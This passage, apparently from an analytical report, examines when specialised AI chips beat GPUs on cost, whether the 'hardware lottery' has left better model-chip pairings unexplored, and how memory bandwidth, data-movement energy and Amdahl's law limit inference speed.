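| 81% (Nvidia chips, efficiency with shrinking formats) | 1.37 | 1.92 | 4.10 |

A lead of about 1.2-fold over CPUs was enough for GPUs, because CPU progress had stalled. If GPUs improve on the 81% trend, a new chip needs a 4.1-fold lead over them to break even over four years. GPUs led CPUs by 3.9-fold in Intel's matrix-multiplication test, and the same lead over today's GPUs would fall just short.

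That row is the hardest for a specialised chip, and its 81% annual GPU improvement is probably too high for the years ahead, since part of it came from number formats that can hardly shrink further. If GPUs improve at 32% or 40% a year instead, a specialised chip needs a lead of about 2-fold. That is still far more than the GPU itself needed, and close to what a specialised chip needed when CPUs were improving fastest.

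The formula also favours the GPU, because it assumes that the buyer always has the newest model. A buyer who would otherwise keep the same GPU for four years gains from any lead the specialised chip has. The figures better fit a company choosing between using one chip design for four years and buying whatever GPUs are on sale each year.

Delay hurts the challenger because GPUs keep improving while it develops its chip. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told Axios that a company starting a design now won't have chips for three years. In that time, GPUs on the 32% trend improve 2.3-fold. A design four times as good as today's GPU would then be only 1.7 times as good as the GPUs available when it arrives, just short of the 1.83 in the table. Its designers can recover part of the loss by planning for newer factories, and a fast team can shorten the wait, as Google did by building its first TPU in 15 months.

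Buyers also lose time. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, consider a bank that can deploy more GPUs within a month but needs nine months to vet a new supplier. Over three years, the new chip has 27 useful months against the GPU's 35, so it must deliver 1.3 times as much value per month to match the GPU. Idle time can cost more than this delay. In their example, a machine costs ten times as much as a GPU server and produces fifteen times as many tokens, so it is cheaper per token if both are equally busy. But if the machine is busy 30% of the time and the GPUs 80%, its purchase cost per token is 1.8 times as high. GPUs are easier to keep busy because they can switch to other work.

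### What an advanced chip costs to design

Chip design has become much more expensive since 2018, though estimates of the cost vary. Thompson and Spanuth put it at $80 million for the newest manufacturing process of the time and $30 million for an older one. The consultancy IBS later put the maximum at $217 million for a 7-nanometre chip and $590 million for a 3-nanometre one (a smaller number means a newer process), according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. IBS estimates $725 million for a 2-nanometre chip, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design for errors). Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, points out that this figure is for a company starting from nothing. Start-ups license most of what they need, and large firms reuse earlier designs.

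Other estimates are lower, some of them much lower. NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* (August 2026) cites industry sources who put the cost of developing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), an academic study of a proposed chip for language models, estimated $35 million at 7 nanometres, a sixth of IBS's maximum. In South Korea, the design house SemiFive took on a 4-nanometre AI chip for about $12.5 million, Digital Today reports, though that price presumably excludes much of the customer's own work, such as the software. Half a billion dollars is probably a fair figure for a large data-centre chip but far too high for a small one.

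The one-time cost has therefore risen perhaps sixfold at the leading edge, but the price of the chip it competes with has risen much more. The $30 million in the original model equals the cost of 300,000 CPUs, while half a billion dollars equals the price of about 15,000 H100s. The H100 figure is based on the selling price rather than the manufacturing cost, but even if Nvidia could make an H100 for a fifth of its price, the figure would be about 75,000, still a quarter of the CPU figure. AI chips now sell in the millions, so a design with even a small share of the market can recover its one-time cost.

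### Chips that pay without a large lead

A very large buyer can recover the cost of designing its own chip through a small percentage saving on hardware. OpenAI budgets about $35 billion for the chips in a one-gigawatt data centre and expects its own chip to cut hardware costs by 20% to 30%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to cut hardware costs by up to 30%*. That would save $7 billion to $10.5 billion. The design cost is perhaps half a billion dollars, which a saving of 1.4% would cover. OpenAI plans ten gigawatts of these chips, which it designs and the chip company Broadcom develops and deploys, as RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* describes.

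A cost reduction of 20% to 30% is a 1.25-fold to 1.43-fold lead in performance per dollar. GPUs improve on that measure by 32% a year, so they make up the difference in 10 to 15 months. The chip can be an excellent investment for OpenAI and still be far from a step change. Large companies would design their own chips even for a lead of a few per cent, so their rush to do so is weak evidence for a second shift on the scale of the one from CPUs to GPUs.

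Part of the saving from a specialised chip may come from owning it rather than from better hardware. In the simulations in *Chiplet Cloud*, the proposed chip generates text up to 106 times as cheaply as rented A100 GPUs. That figure is a factor of 12.7 from owning the chips instead of renting them, multiplied by about 8 from the design. Against Google's TPU v4, the total is 19.9, with a factor of 12.4 from owning and 1.6 from the design. Avoiding a supplier's profit margin is a good reason for a company to build its own chips, but the saving comes only once, and a price cut by Nvidia could remove much of it. Some buyers may want a custom chip to help them get such a price cut. Rasgon described one to Axios as something to have "in my pocket" when negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive.

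Frequent redesign also reduces the lead a specialised chip needs. If GPUs improve by 32% a year, the chip needs a lead of 1.83 times if its owner keeps the design for four years, but only 1.15 times if a successor arrives after one. In March 2026 Meta announced four generations of its own chip, to be released six months apart, according to HCLTech's *Generative AI and custom silicon*. HCLTech sells chip-design services, so it has an interest in the trend. A company on such a schedule must pay for each new design, though successive generations share much of their design and software. Only the largest buyers can do this, and even they keep buying GPUs. Axios notes that Nvidia's chips can still be cheaper overall because they do so much work for their price.

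### When the models change

*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the case for an ASIC depends on the stability and volume of its work. If a design takes three years and the chip then runs for four, its designers have to guess what models will look like seven years ahead. If they guess wrong and the chip becomes useless after two years of use, it has to do all its work in half the time, so the lead it needs on the 32% trend doubles to 3.7-fold.

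Google's TPU had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientNet, an image model that filters each channel of an image separately, which reduces the arithmetic eight- or ninefold. The TPU multiplies on a grid of 128 by 128 units and fills it by combining many channels at once. With one channel and a filter of three by three pixels, at most 9 of every 128 units are in use. The TPU could run the new model, but it lost most of the advantage of its large grid. A later version of the model, EfficientNet-X, went back to ordinary filters in some layers to suit the chip.

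The usual reply is that the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, has lasted since 2017. That is longer than the seven years a chip designer has to look ahead, so the reply has some merit, but a transformer of 2026 puts different demands on a chip from one of 2017. Newer versions let groups of attention heads share stored data, which raised the largest economical batch size from 128 to 1,024 in the simulations of *Chiplet Cloud*. Ali and colleagues argue that AI agents have had the opposite effect, because each step of an agent's task has to wait for the one before and is hard to batch. A chip tuned closely to one balance of memory and arithmetic may still run next year's transformer, but at a higher cost than its owner planned.

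Designers can reduce the risk from such changes by making the chip more flexible. *Chiplet Cloud* estimates that a chip tuned to one language model runs others at 1.1 to 1.5 times the cost of a chip made for them, while a compromise design for eight models costs 1.16 times as much on average. If the alternative is a chance of losing half the chip's life, the extra 16% is worth paying once that chance exceeds about one in six. Supporting a broader range of models sacrifices more performance per watt. Zhang and colleagues used a search program to design chips on paper, and those for a single model were projected to deliver 3.7 times the performance per watt of a TPU v3, against 2.4 times for one that had to serve a mix of vision and language models. Neither design would offer much protection against a successor to the transformer that relied on different arithmetic.

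The other extreme is a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that the one-time cost of such a chip, made on an old, cheap process, would be $250 a unit for 10,000 units and $2.50 a unit for a million. Its maker would therefore have to sell a great many before the model went out of date.

GPUs limit the loss from choosing the wrong specialised chip, because they can run whatever that chip cannot. A company that abandons its chip loses the money it spent on it, but Ali and colleagues point out that it can move the work to GPUs and accept slower answers. This is easier for a company that already owns many GPUs, which is another advantage of size.

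### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth were less worried about AI than about other uses of computing. When nearly all software ran on the same kind of chip, a faster CPU for office computers also helped climate scientists. As the largest users move to their own chips, they stop funding the CPU improvements that everyone shared. Thompson and Spanuth describe a fast lane, in which deep learning gets chips that suit it, and a slow lane of users who stay with CPUs that barely improve.

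Some work stays on general-purpose chips because it is hard to specialise for. Databases have plenty of users, but their requests arrive unpredictably and often have to be handled in order. If two withdrawals of $100 reach an account holding $125 at the same moment, a chip that processes them in parallel may approve both. Climate modelling could benefit from special chips but has too few users to pay for them. The same is increasingly true of scientific supercomputing. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) estimates that the one-time engineering for a top machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which most government agencies cannot afford.

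Users who can't fund their own specialised chips fall less far behind than they otherwise would, since scientists can often use chips developed for other markets. Supercomputers with specialised processors, mostly GPUs, improved their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those with CPUs alone. Cloud companies can also rent specialised chips to users who could never finance one. In both cases, users must adapt their work to a chip made for a different purpose, which will get harder as AI chips move further from general arithmetic.

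Within AI, a new kind of neural network that runs badly on existing chips has too few users to justify a specialised chip, and it will struggle to attract more without one.

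## The argument that AI hardware has been under-explored

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, argued that a lack of suitable hardware has held back good ideas since the beginnings of computing. She defined a hardware lottery as a case in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If such cases are common, engineers may have explored only a small part of the possible combinations of model and chip, and an untried combination could produce a step change.

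### How the argument runs

Hooker's essay is partly a history, but its argument comes down to four steps:

1. Researchers judge an idea by its results on the machines they have, so ideas that suit those machines look better than they would elsewhere.
2. Chip makers design for ideas that have already succeeded. A new chip is slow and expensive to develop, and it pays only if the work it was made for lasts more than three years.
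3. Each generation of chips therefore widens the gap between the favoured ideas and the others.
4. An idea's poor showing on today's chips is thus weak evidence against it, and the best combination of model and chip may be one that nobody has tried.

There is plenty of evidence that researchers shape their ideas to fit the chips. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how researchers habitually turn complex tasks into chains of matrix multiplications, because these can use software tuned over decades. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) gives an example from computer vision, robust fitting, which means finding the line or shape that best matches data full of errors. To run it on GPUs, researchers recast it as a machine-learning problem, although large networks can use a lot of energy and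 may fail on data unlike their training data.

Researchers have also adapted language models to the chips. A transformer rereads stored data about every earlier token as it produces text, and grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share that data. According to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), this and related changes let models go from handling thousands of tokens at a time to hundreds of thousands, without a fundamental redesign of the hardware.

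The fourth step needs more care, because an unfair test provides only weak evidence against an idea and none for it. Hooker says only that the next breakthrough may need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes further, calling the use of transformers for every task a structural error and attributing it to GPUs making transformers the easiest choice. Seol's main evidence is that brain regions with different functions also differ in structure. That is a reason to try more varied designs, but transformers could still be the best choice as well as the easiest.

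### Babbage, Lisp and the lost decades

Hooker's oldest case is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because the parts were hard to make precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

The most important case is neural networks. Researchers first described backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in 1963, reinvented it twice, and by 1989 had combined it with convolutional networks. By Hooker's count, neural networks took roughly three more decades to gain wide acceptance. Hooker blames the delay largely on CPUs, which were badly suited to matrix multiplication. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

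Software also played a part. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, languages that suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit rules. Neural-network researchers had no clearly suitable language until Matlab gained a neural-network toolbox around 1992. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the tools.

These cases support the argument to different degrees. Babbage's engine needed better engineering than was available, and it did not lose to a rival design that better suited the machines of the day. The Lisp case is closer to a true lottery, though nobody can say how much sooner neural networks would have spread with better software.

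The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* points out that early neural-network ideas had to wait for large datasets as well as computing power, so hardware may not fully explain the delay. Cireşan's 2010 digit-recognition experiment helps separate the two factors because it used decades-old methods on a long-established task, and the GPU was the main novelty. The experiment supports Hooker's argument because it beat the record, but the margin was narrow. The much bigger success of 2012 also needed 1.3 million labelled photographs.

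The GPU's lead in Intel's matrix-multiplication test equalled only a few years of CPU progress at its peak rate, so for most of the lost decades neural networks probably lacked computing power in general rather than the right kind of chip. The GPU became decisive only after CPU progress had stalled.

Google's 16,000 cores don't change this conclusion much. Even if one GPU matched ten quad-core CPUs, four GPUs would replace only 160 cores. The remaining factor of 100 must have other causes, probably better software and the difficulty of coordinating so many cores.

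### Capsule networks

The standard modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published in 2017. Each unit of an ordinary network outputs a single number, while a capsule outputs several, which are meant to describe a part of an object. The network uses each part's numbers to predict which larger object the part belongs to, then combines these predictions as votes. This voting takes many small matrix multiplications, but accelerators are most efficient with a few large ones.

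In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard describe running into this problem in their own research. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports that their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of their conventional network. But it ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the leading software frameworks of the time, and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes.

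Frameworks get their speed from a small set of hand-tuned routines, called kernels. A researcher with a new operation can either assemble it from existing kernels or have a compiler generate a new one. Barham and Isard found that assembling it was easiest and performed best, but the program then copied and rearranged about a hundred times as much data as necessary. One compiler took 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat a hand-written one, and a full model may need many kernels. For an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times too slow after an hour's search.

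The experience shows that running time on a GPU can be a poor guide to how much computation an idea inherently needs. But it is stronger evidence about software than about hardware, because a better program could have avoided most of the copying. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project at Princeton, used a compiler of this kind to make capsule networks train 2.2 times as fast on the same sort of hardware. AI systems that write kernels may reduce such obstacles further. In *KernelFoundry* (2026), 70% of the generated kernels ran faster than versions tuned for a different GPU.

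Capsule networks, the best-documented case of the hardware lottery, may also have been a weak idea. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, examined the original design and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be its main strength. If they are right, capsule networks would still have failed with better kernels, only sooner.

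### Moving code from one chip to another

Capsule networks are a single case, which Barham and Isard wrote about because they had run into the problem themselves. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, looked for the same problem in a broader sample. They ranked the functions in each of three frameworks (TensorFlow, PyTorch and Google's newer JAX) by how often they appear in public Python code. They selected the 20 most used functions and a random sample of the others, leaving 63 to 65 functions per framework after exclusions. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU.

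| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Failed wholly or partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among those that ran on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Failure rates on an A100 GPU were almost the same as on the older T4. The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the function for that chip.

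The slowdowns are a poor guide to real work, even though 81% of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Sorting a list went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948, about 6,000 times as long, but most of that delay is probably set-up time, because the job is so small. Convolution, which accounts for most of the computation in many image networks, went from 46 milliseconds to 67, about 1.5 times as long. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that training runs last much longer than their tests. Their sample also includes functions that have little to do with the chip, such as one for logging.

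The most informative comparison is between frameworks on the same TPU. PyTorch, whose TPU support was added later in a separate library, failed on 44% of its sampled functions, while JAX, which Google built with TPUs in mind, failed on 3%. The two samples contain different functions, but the hardware is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Nearly all of the JAX functions also worked on the GPU, so switching chips doesn't have to be difficult, but it still is for a researcher with years of PyTorch code.

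Hooker and Neil Thompson are among the paper's authors, and Thompson's economic model predicts a similar divide between fast and slow lanes. The counts are easy to check because the team published its tests, but they support only the claim that moving away from mainstream hardware is difficult. They don't show whether any alternative is better.

### Luck or merit

Matrix multiplication may have become dominant in AI for a physical reason. Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it, and large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Engineers who started again without GPUs or CUDA would still find such work energy-efficient. On this view, the transformer suits the GPU because both save energy by reusing data that has already been moved.

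This objection is strong against ideas that need scattered memory accesses for each small calculation, because such ideas would run inefficiently on almost any chip with separate memory. It is weaker against capsule networks, where most of the data movement was avoidable, and it might not apply at all to devices that calculate inside the memory.

Another objection comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods using ever more computing have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg apply this to the hardware lottery and say deep learning "won fair and square" because it scaled. Shared hardware may even make the contest fairer, since everyone's ideas run on the same machines and benefit when those machines improve.

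One reply is that whether a method scales depends on the chips it runs on. A method that would improve steadily on different hardware can appear not to scale on a GPU, and Sutton's rule would then favour whichever methods happened to suit GPUs. The reasoning is fair, but it doesn't include an example of a method that GPUs have held back in this way.

Hooker replies that scaling has limits. In the 2020 essay, Hooker noted that one image network had nearly twice as many parameters as its predecessor, but its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%, and compared pursuing human-like intelligence by scaling to building a ladder to the moon. That pessimism now looks mistaken, because larger models built in much the same way have since become far more capable.

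Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) shifted the emphasis to efficiency. The best small models on a public leaderboard doubled their average score in two years, from 39% to 77%, and Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, repeats the point. But this comparison is by parameter count, and a small model trained on more text can use as much computing as a large one. The small models are also transformers that run on the same GPUs, so while they are good evidence that performance doesn't depend only on size, they are almost no evidence that the hardware is wrong.

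The 2024 essay makes a stronger argument about how networks learn. Training usually shows a model every example the same number of times and minimises the average error, so the model learns common patterns early and uses much of its extra capacity on rare ones. Learning something new can also damage what the model learned earlier. Hooker concludes from these weaknesses that current architectures are probably not final. That seems likely, but the next architecture could run on GPUs, as the transformer does.

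Algorithms do sometimes improve by large leaps. One example from Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg is k-d trees, which speed up the search for similar items by dividing the data into branches. They credit k-d trees with a gain similar to the roughly 30,000-fold gain from hardware between 1980 and 2020. GPUs handle this kind of branching work badly, so researchers who test everything on GPUs might overlook an equivalent algorithm for AI. Such leaps are rare, however. They also cite MIT data in which algorithms went from needing time proportional to the square of the problem's size to time proportional to the size itself at a rate of 0.5% a year.

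### The money spent on rival chips

One objection is that investors have put billions of dollars into rivals to the GPU since about 2016, and if much better hardware were easy to find, one of those companies should have found it by now. Hooker had already argued in the essay that the start-ups were trying to speed up the neural networks everyone was using. Money was short for analogue, optical and neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, which had no immediate commercial use. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had committed $1.5 billion to microelectronics in 2018, but Hooker doubted that even sums of this size were enough, since hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. $1.5 billion is less than 0.5% of the average annual revenue that Nvidia has suggested it will earn from 2025 to 2027.

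The reply is right about the models, but it doesn't show that chips for today's models are under-explored. Companies have tried very different designs for the same networks, including the early SRAM-only chips from Cerebras and Groq. The hardware lottery therefore gives little reason to expect a large undiscovered gain in running transformers. It applies much better to co-design, where both the model and the chip could depart from the mainstream. Few teams try this, because they would have to bet on an unproven model and an unproven chip at the same time.

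Chip makers do respond to ideas that are close to the mainstream. In 2020 Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips would better support compressing a model by deleting individual weights or by storing different weights with different precision. Nvidia's chips now support restricted versions of both. The A100 can skip deleted weights if they follow a fixed pattern of two in every four, and Blackwell can multiply 4-bit numbers but cannot switch formats from one small block to the next. These GPUs are still poorly suited to the more flexible versions that Hooker described.

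A second shift, to chips more specialised than GPUs, could make exploration harder. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers might marginalise alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated passes instead of writing one token after another. The general concern is sound, but text diffusion is an odd example, because working on many tokens at once suits GPUs well and most such models are built from transformer layers. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg consider hardware already too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches as they emerge. They would rather add flexibility to existing accelerators, as Nvidia once did with its graphics chips.

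### What would settle it

Nobody can observe research that people didn't do, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The historical cases can't resolve this, because they are all ideas that we now know to be good. A fair sample would also include ideas that never found suitable hardware and would have failed anyway, but nobody has a list of them.

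Recent work has mostly restated the argument. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the engineer Jason Eshraghian says that brilliant ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't map onto GPUs, but also that engineers already apply brain-inspired principles such as sparsity on ordinary chips and have put them into products. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a network in which each unit depends only on its neighbours, and calls the design a bet on future neuromorphic and in-memory chips. For now, the network trains on GPUs as a standard convolutional network. Until someone runs it on the hardware it is meant for, it is better evidence that GPUs can accommodate such designs than that they exclude them.

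An idea that fits current hardware badly also becomes easier to test as chips improve. If it runs ten times slower than it would on suitable hardware, that handicap equals about four years of progress in the efficiency of Nvidia's chips, or seven and a half years of progress in speed per chip at 16 bits. Researchers can therefore test it now about as easily as they could have tested a well-fitting idea several years ago. Such tests should reveal any alternative that is clearly better at small scale, but they would miss one whose advantage appears only in very large models, where a tenfold slowdown would be impractical.

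Researchers could learn more without building a chip if they compared equally accurate models by the minimum arithmetic and data movement they need, instead of by running time. A model that needed much less of both but still ran slowly would be a real sign of a hardware lottery. Barham and Isard's capsule network came close, needing a quarter of the arithmetic, but doubts later grew about whether capsules work as intended.

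The strongest confirmation of the thesis would be a model that performs poorly on GPUs but, on a chip designed for it and made with comparable manufacturing technology, matches the quality of a transformer on a GPU while using less energy or money. The advantage would have to persist as the models grow. The thesis would weaken if AI-written kernels let unusual models run close to the limits of existing chips and those models still did worse than transformers. It would weaken further if neuromorphic or analogue machines gained mature software and, after years of use, nobody had found a model that did better on them.

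## What physics and arithmetic allow

Any chip, even one with an untried design, must fetch data from memory, use energy to do so, and complete the parts of the job that it does not speed up. These limits still allow much better chips, but when a language model is generating an answer, most of the possible improvement is in memory rather than arithmetic.

### The energy cost of moving data

The standard energy figures come from Horowitz (2014), *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. They are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, and apply to a chip made on a 45-nanometre process. Sze, an engineer at MIT, reproduces them in a set of slides, and Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, list them alongside Google's later figures for 7 nanometres.

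| Operation on a 32-bit number | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.9 pJ | – |
| Multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Read from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ | – |
| Read from ordinary off-chip memory | 640 pJ | about 650 pJ |
| Read from HBM | – | 125 to 225 pJ |

In 2014, a read from off-chip memory took as much energy as 170 multiplications. By 7 nanometres, multiplication took 2.8 times less energy, while a read from ordinary memory took as much as before. HBM cut the energy of a read by a factor of 3 to 5, roughly matching the saving in multiplication, so a read from HBM still takes as much energy as 95 to 170 multiplications. Recent estimates for HBM run from 3 pJ per bit in *FlashAccel* (2026) to 6.6 pJ per bit in *LLMET* (2026), or 96 to 211 pJ for 32 bits, which is no clear improvement.

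Smaller number formats save energy on both arithmetic and fetching data, but they save more on arithmetic. In Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one, while fetching 8 bits takes a quarter of the energy of fetching 32. *Any-Rate* (2026) takes its figures from recent research chips, which perform 88 trillion operations per joule and use 3.7 pJ to read each bit from external memory. At those rates, fetching one 8-bit weight takes as much energy as 2,600 operations.

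Distance is the main reason. Sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. *RPU* (2026) puts the energy at 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre inside a memory chip. Moving an 8-bit number one millimetre therefore takes eight times the energy that Horowitz gives for multiplying it. Large on-chip memories also have long wires. *LLMET* lists about 0.5 pJ per bit for a 40-megabyte SRAM and 2.8 pJ for a one-gigabyte SRAM on the same process, so a very large SRAM loses much of its energy advantage over HBM.

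Chips save most of this energy by reusing the numbers they fetch. Google's TPU passes numbers from one multiplier to the next across a grid. Jouppi says in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that this reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold. According to *TPU v4* (2023), the TPU v4's grid uses each input 128 times, compared with 4 times in the matrix units of Nvidia's A100. Decoding for a single user allows almost no such reuse.

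### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular job:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, a ratio of 591 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits programs that do fewer operations than this per byte read, and arithmetic speed limits those that do more.

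A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the H100 must read all the weights, which takes 21 milliseconds, so it can decode at most 48 tokens a second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore busy about 0.3% of the time.

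A chip with ten times the arithmetic and the same memory would still decode at most 48 tokens a second. According to Patel and Singh, Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic as the H100 but reads memory faster, at 4.8 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 69 tokens.

Changing the model can help more. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token. For a single user, its limit on the same chip is 3.6 times that of a conventional model of the same size. The advantage shrinks in large batches because different tokens need different weights.

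With N requests in a batch, each weight is used in 2N operations, so a batch of about 300 keeps the H100's memory and arithmetic units equally busy. Total output could then reach about 14,000 tokens a second, though each user would still get no more than 48. A 1,000-token prompt puts prefill well past this balance point, at 2,000 operations per byte. Adding arithmetic capacity therefore speeds up prefill and, for the same reason, training.

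The batch size of 300 is an optimistic estimate for decoding because it accounts only for reading the weights. The chip must also read each request's KV cache, which stores data about earlier tokens. Patel and Singh put this cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model with about 4,000 tokens of context and 16-bit cache values. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after the weights it has room for seven such requests. Adding chips would make room for 300, but the requests' caches would total 400 gigabytes, nearly six times as much as the weights. At this context length, the intensity could not exceed about 110 operations per byte at any batch size, so more arithmetic capacity would not speed up decoding.

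In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate similar figures for larger models. With 32 requests, they get 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 33% a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain in single-user decoding speed equals about eight years of progress in memory bandwidth.

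### Trading capacity for bandwidth

Groq's first chip reads 80 terabytes a second from its SRAM, 24 times as much as an H100 reads from its HBM, but the SRAM holds only 0.23 gigabytes. Storing the weights in the example would take 305 such chips. Patel and Singh report that, in practice, serving a 70-billion-weight model takes about 576 chips in nine racks.

Those 576 chips have about 14,000 times the memory bandwidth of one H100, yet Patel and Singh put the speed for each user at about 300 tokens a second, only six times the H100's limit. Each layer of the model needs the previous layer's result, so at any moment most of the chips cannot work on a given token. Passing results between chips also takes time. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated that Groq's design is among the best for decoding if communication takes no time, but not with realistic delays.

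Cerebras avoids many of these links by making one chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so two would hold the weights, but each has 57 times the area of an H100. A piece the size of an H100 would hold about 0.8 gigabytes. Newer factories are unlikely to increase that figure much, because SRAM cells have shrunk slowly. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports that SRAM at 7 nanometres is about a fifth as dense as it would be if it had scaled ideally from 65 nanometres.

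Other memories have different ratios of capacity to bandwidth. The last column below shows how long it takes to read the whole memory once. If weights fill the memory, this is also the minimum time per token for one user.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB | 80,000 GB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Low-capacity HBM (proposed) | 0.77 GB | 256 GB/s | 3 ms |
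| HBM on an H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 24 ms |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 29 ms |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash (in development) | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 313 ms |

When the goal is fast answers for a single user, SRAM has far more bandwidth than the links between chips allow it to use, and HBM has more capacity than the task needs. *RPU* proposes an HBM with much less capacity, which would use 1.45 pJ per bit instead of 3.44. It would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. Ma and Patterson report that HBM bandwidth became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, so this would be a large gain if the manufactured memory achieves it.

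High-bandwidth flash stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. *FlashAccel* reports that reading a bit from a prototype takes 8 pJ, 2.7 times as much as from HBM. It still projects 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens per joule as a group of H200s, because the system's higher throughput outweighs the extra energy per read. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights but not the KV cache.

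Designers can also shorten the wires between the processor and memory. Ma and Patterson expect that placing the processor directly under an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of 2 to 3 at the same bandwidth, though a stack is harder to cool. Doing the calculation inside the memory chip would shorten the distance further, but they found it too hard to write software that runs large models this way.

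Davies and colleagues conclude that memory like HBM will remain the better choice for most serving. In their model, SRAM-only designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective at moderate speeds. They all work at Nvidia, whose GPUs rely on HBM, but their conclusion follows from the figures for capacity. SRAM makes sense mainly for customers who will pay extra for speed.

### Amdahl's law

A chip that speeds up only part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a chip makes a fraction p of the running time s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

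speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a chip speeds up a fraction p of the running time by a factor of s, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Ivanov's team found that matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time when training BERT. A chip that made it instantaneous would have trained BERT only 2.6 times as fast.

Single-user decoding on real GPUs follows the same pattern. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran a 7-billion-weight model on several Nvidia GPUs. The L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81% of the speed its memory allows, so 19% of its time went on other things. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27% of the speed its memory allows. If the H100 sped up only the memory reads, by Amdahl's law it would be 3.8 times as fast as the L4, and Chen measured 4.2 times.

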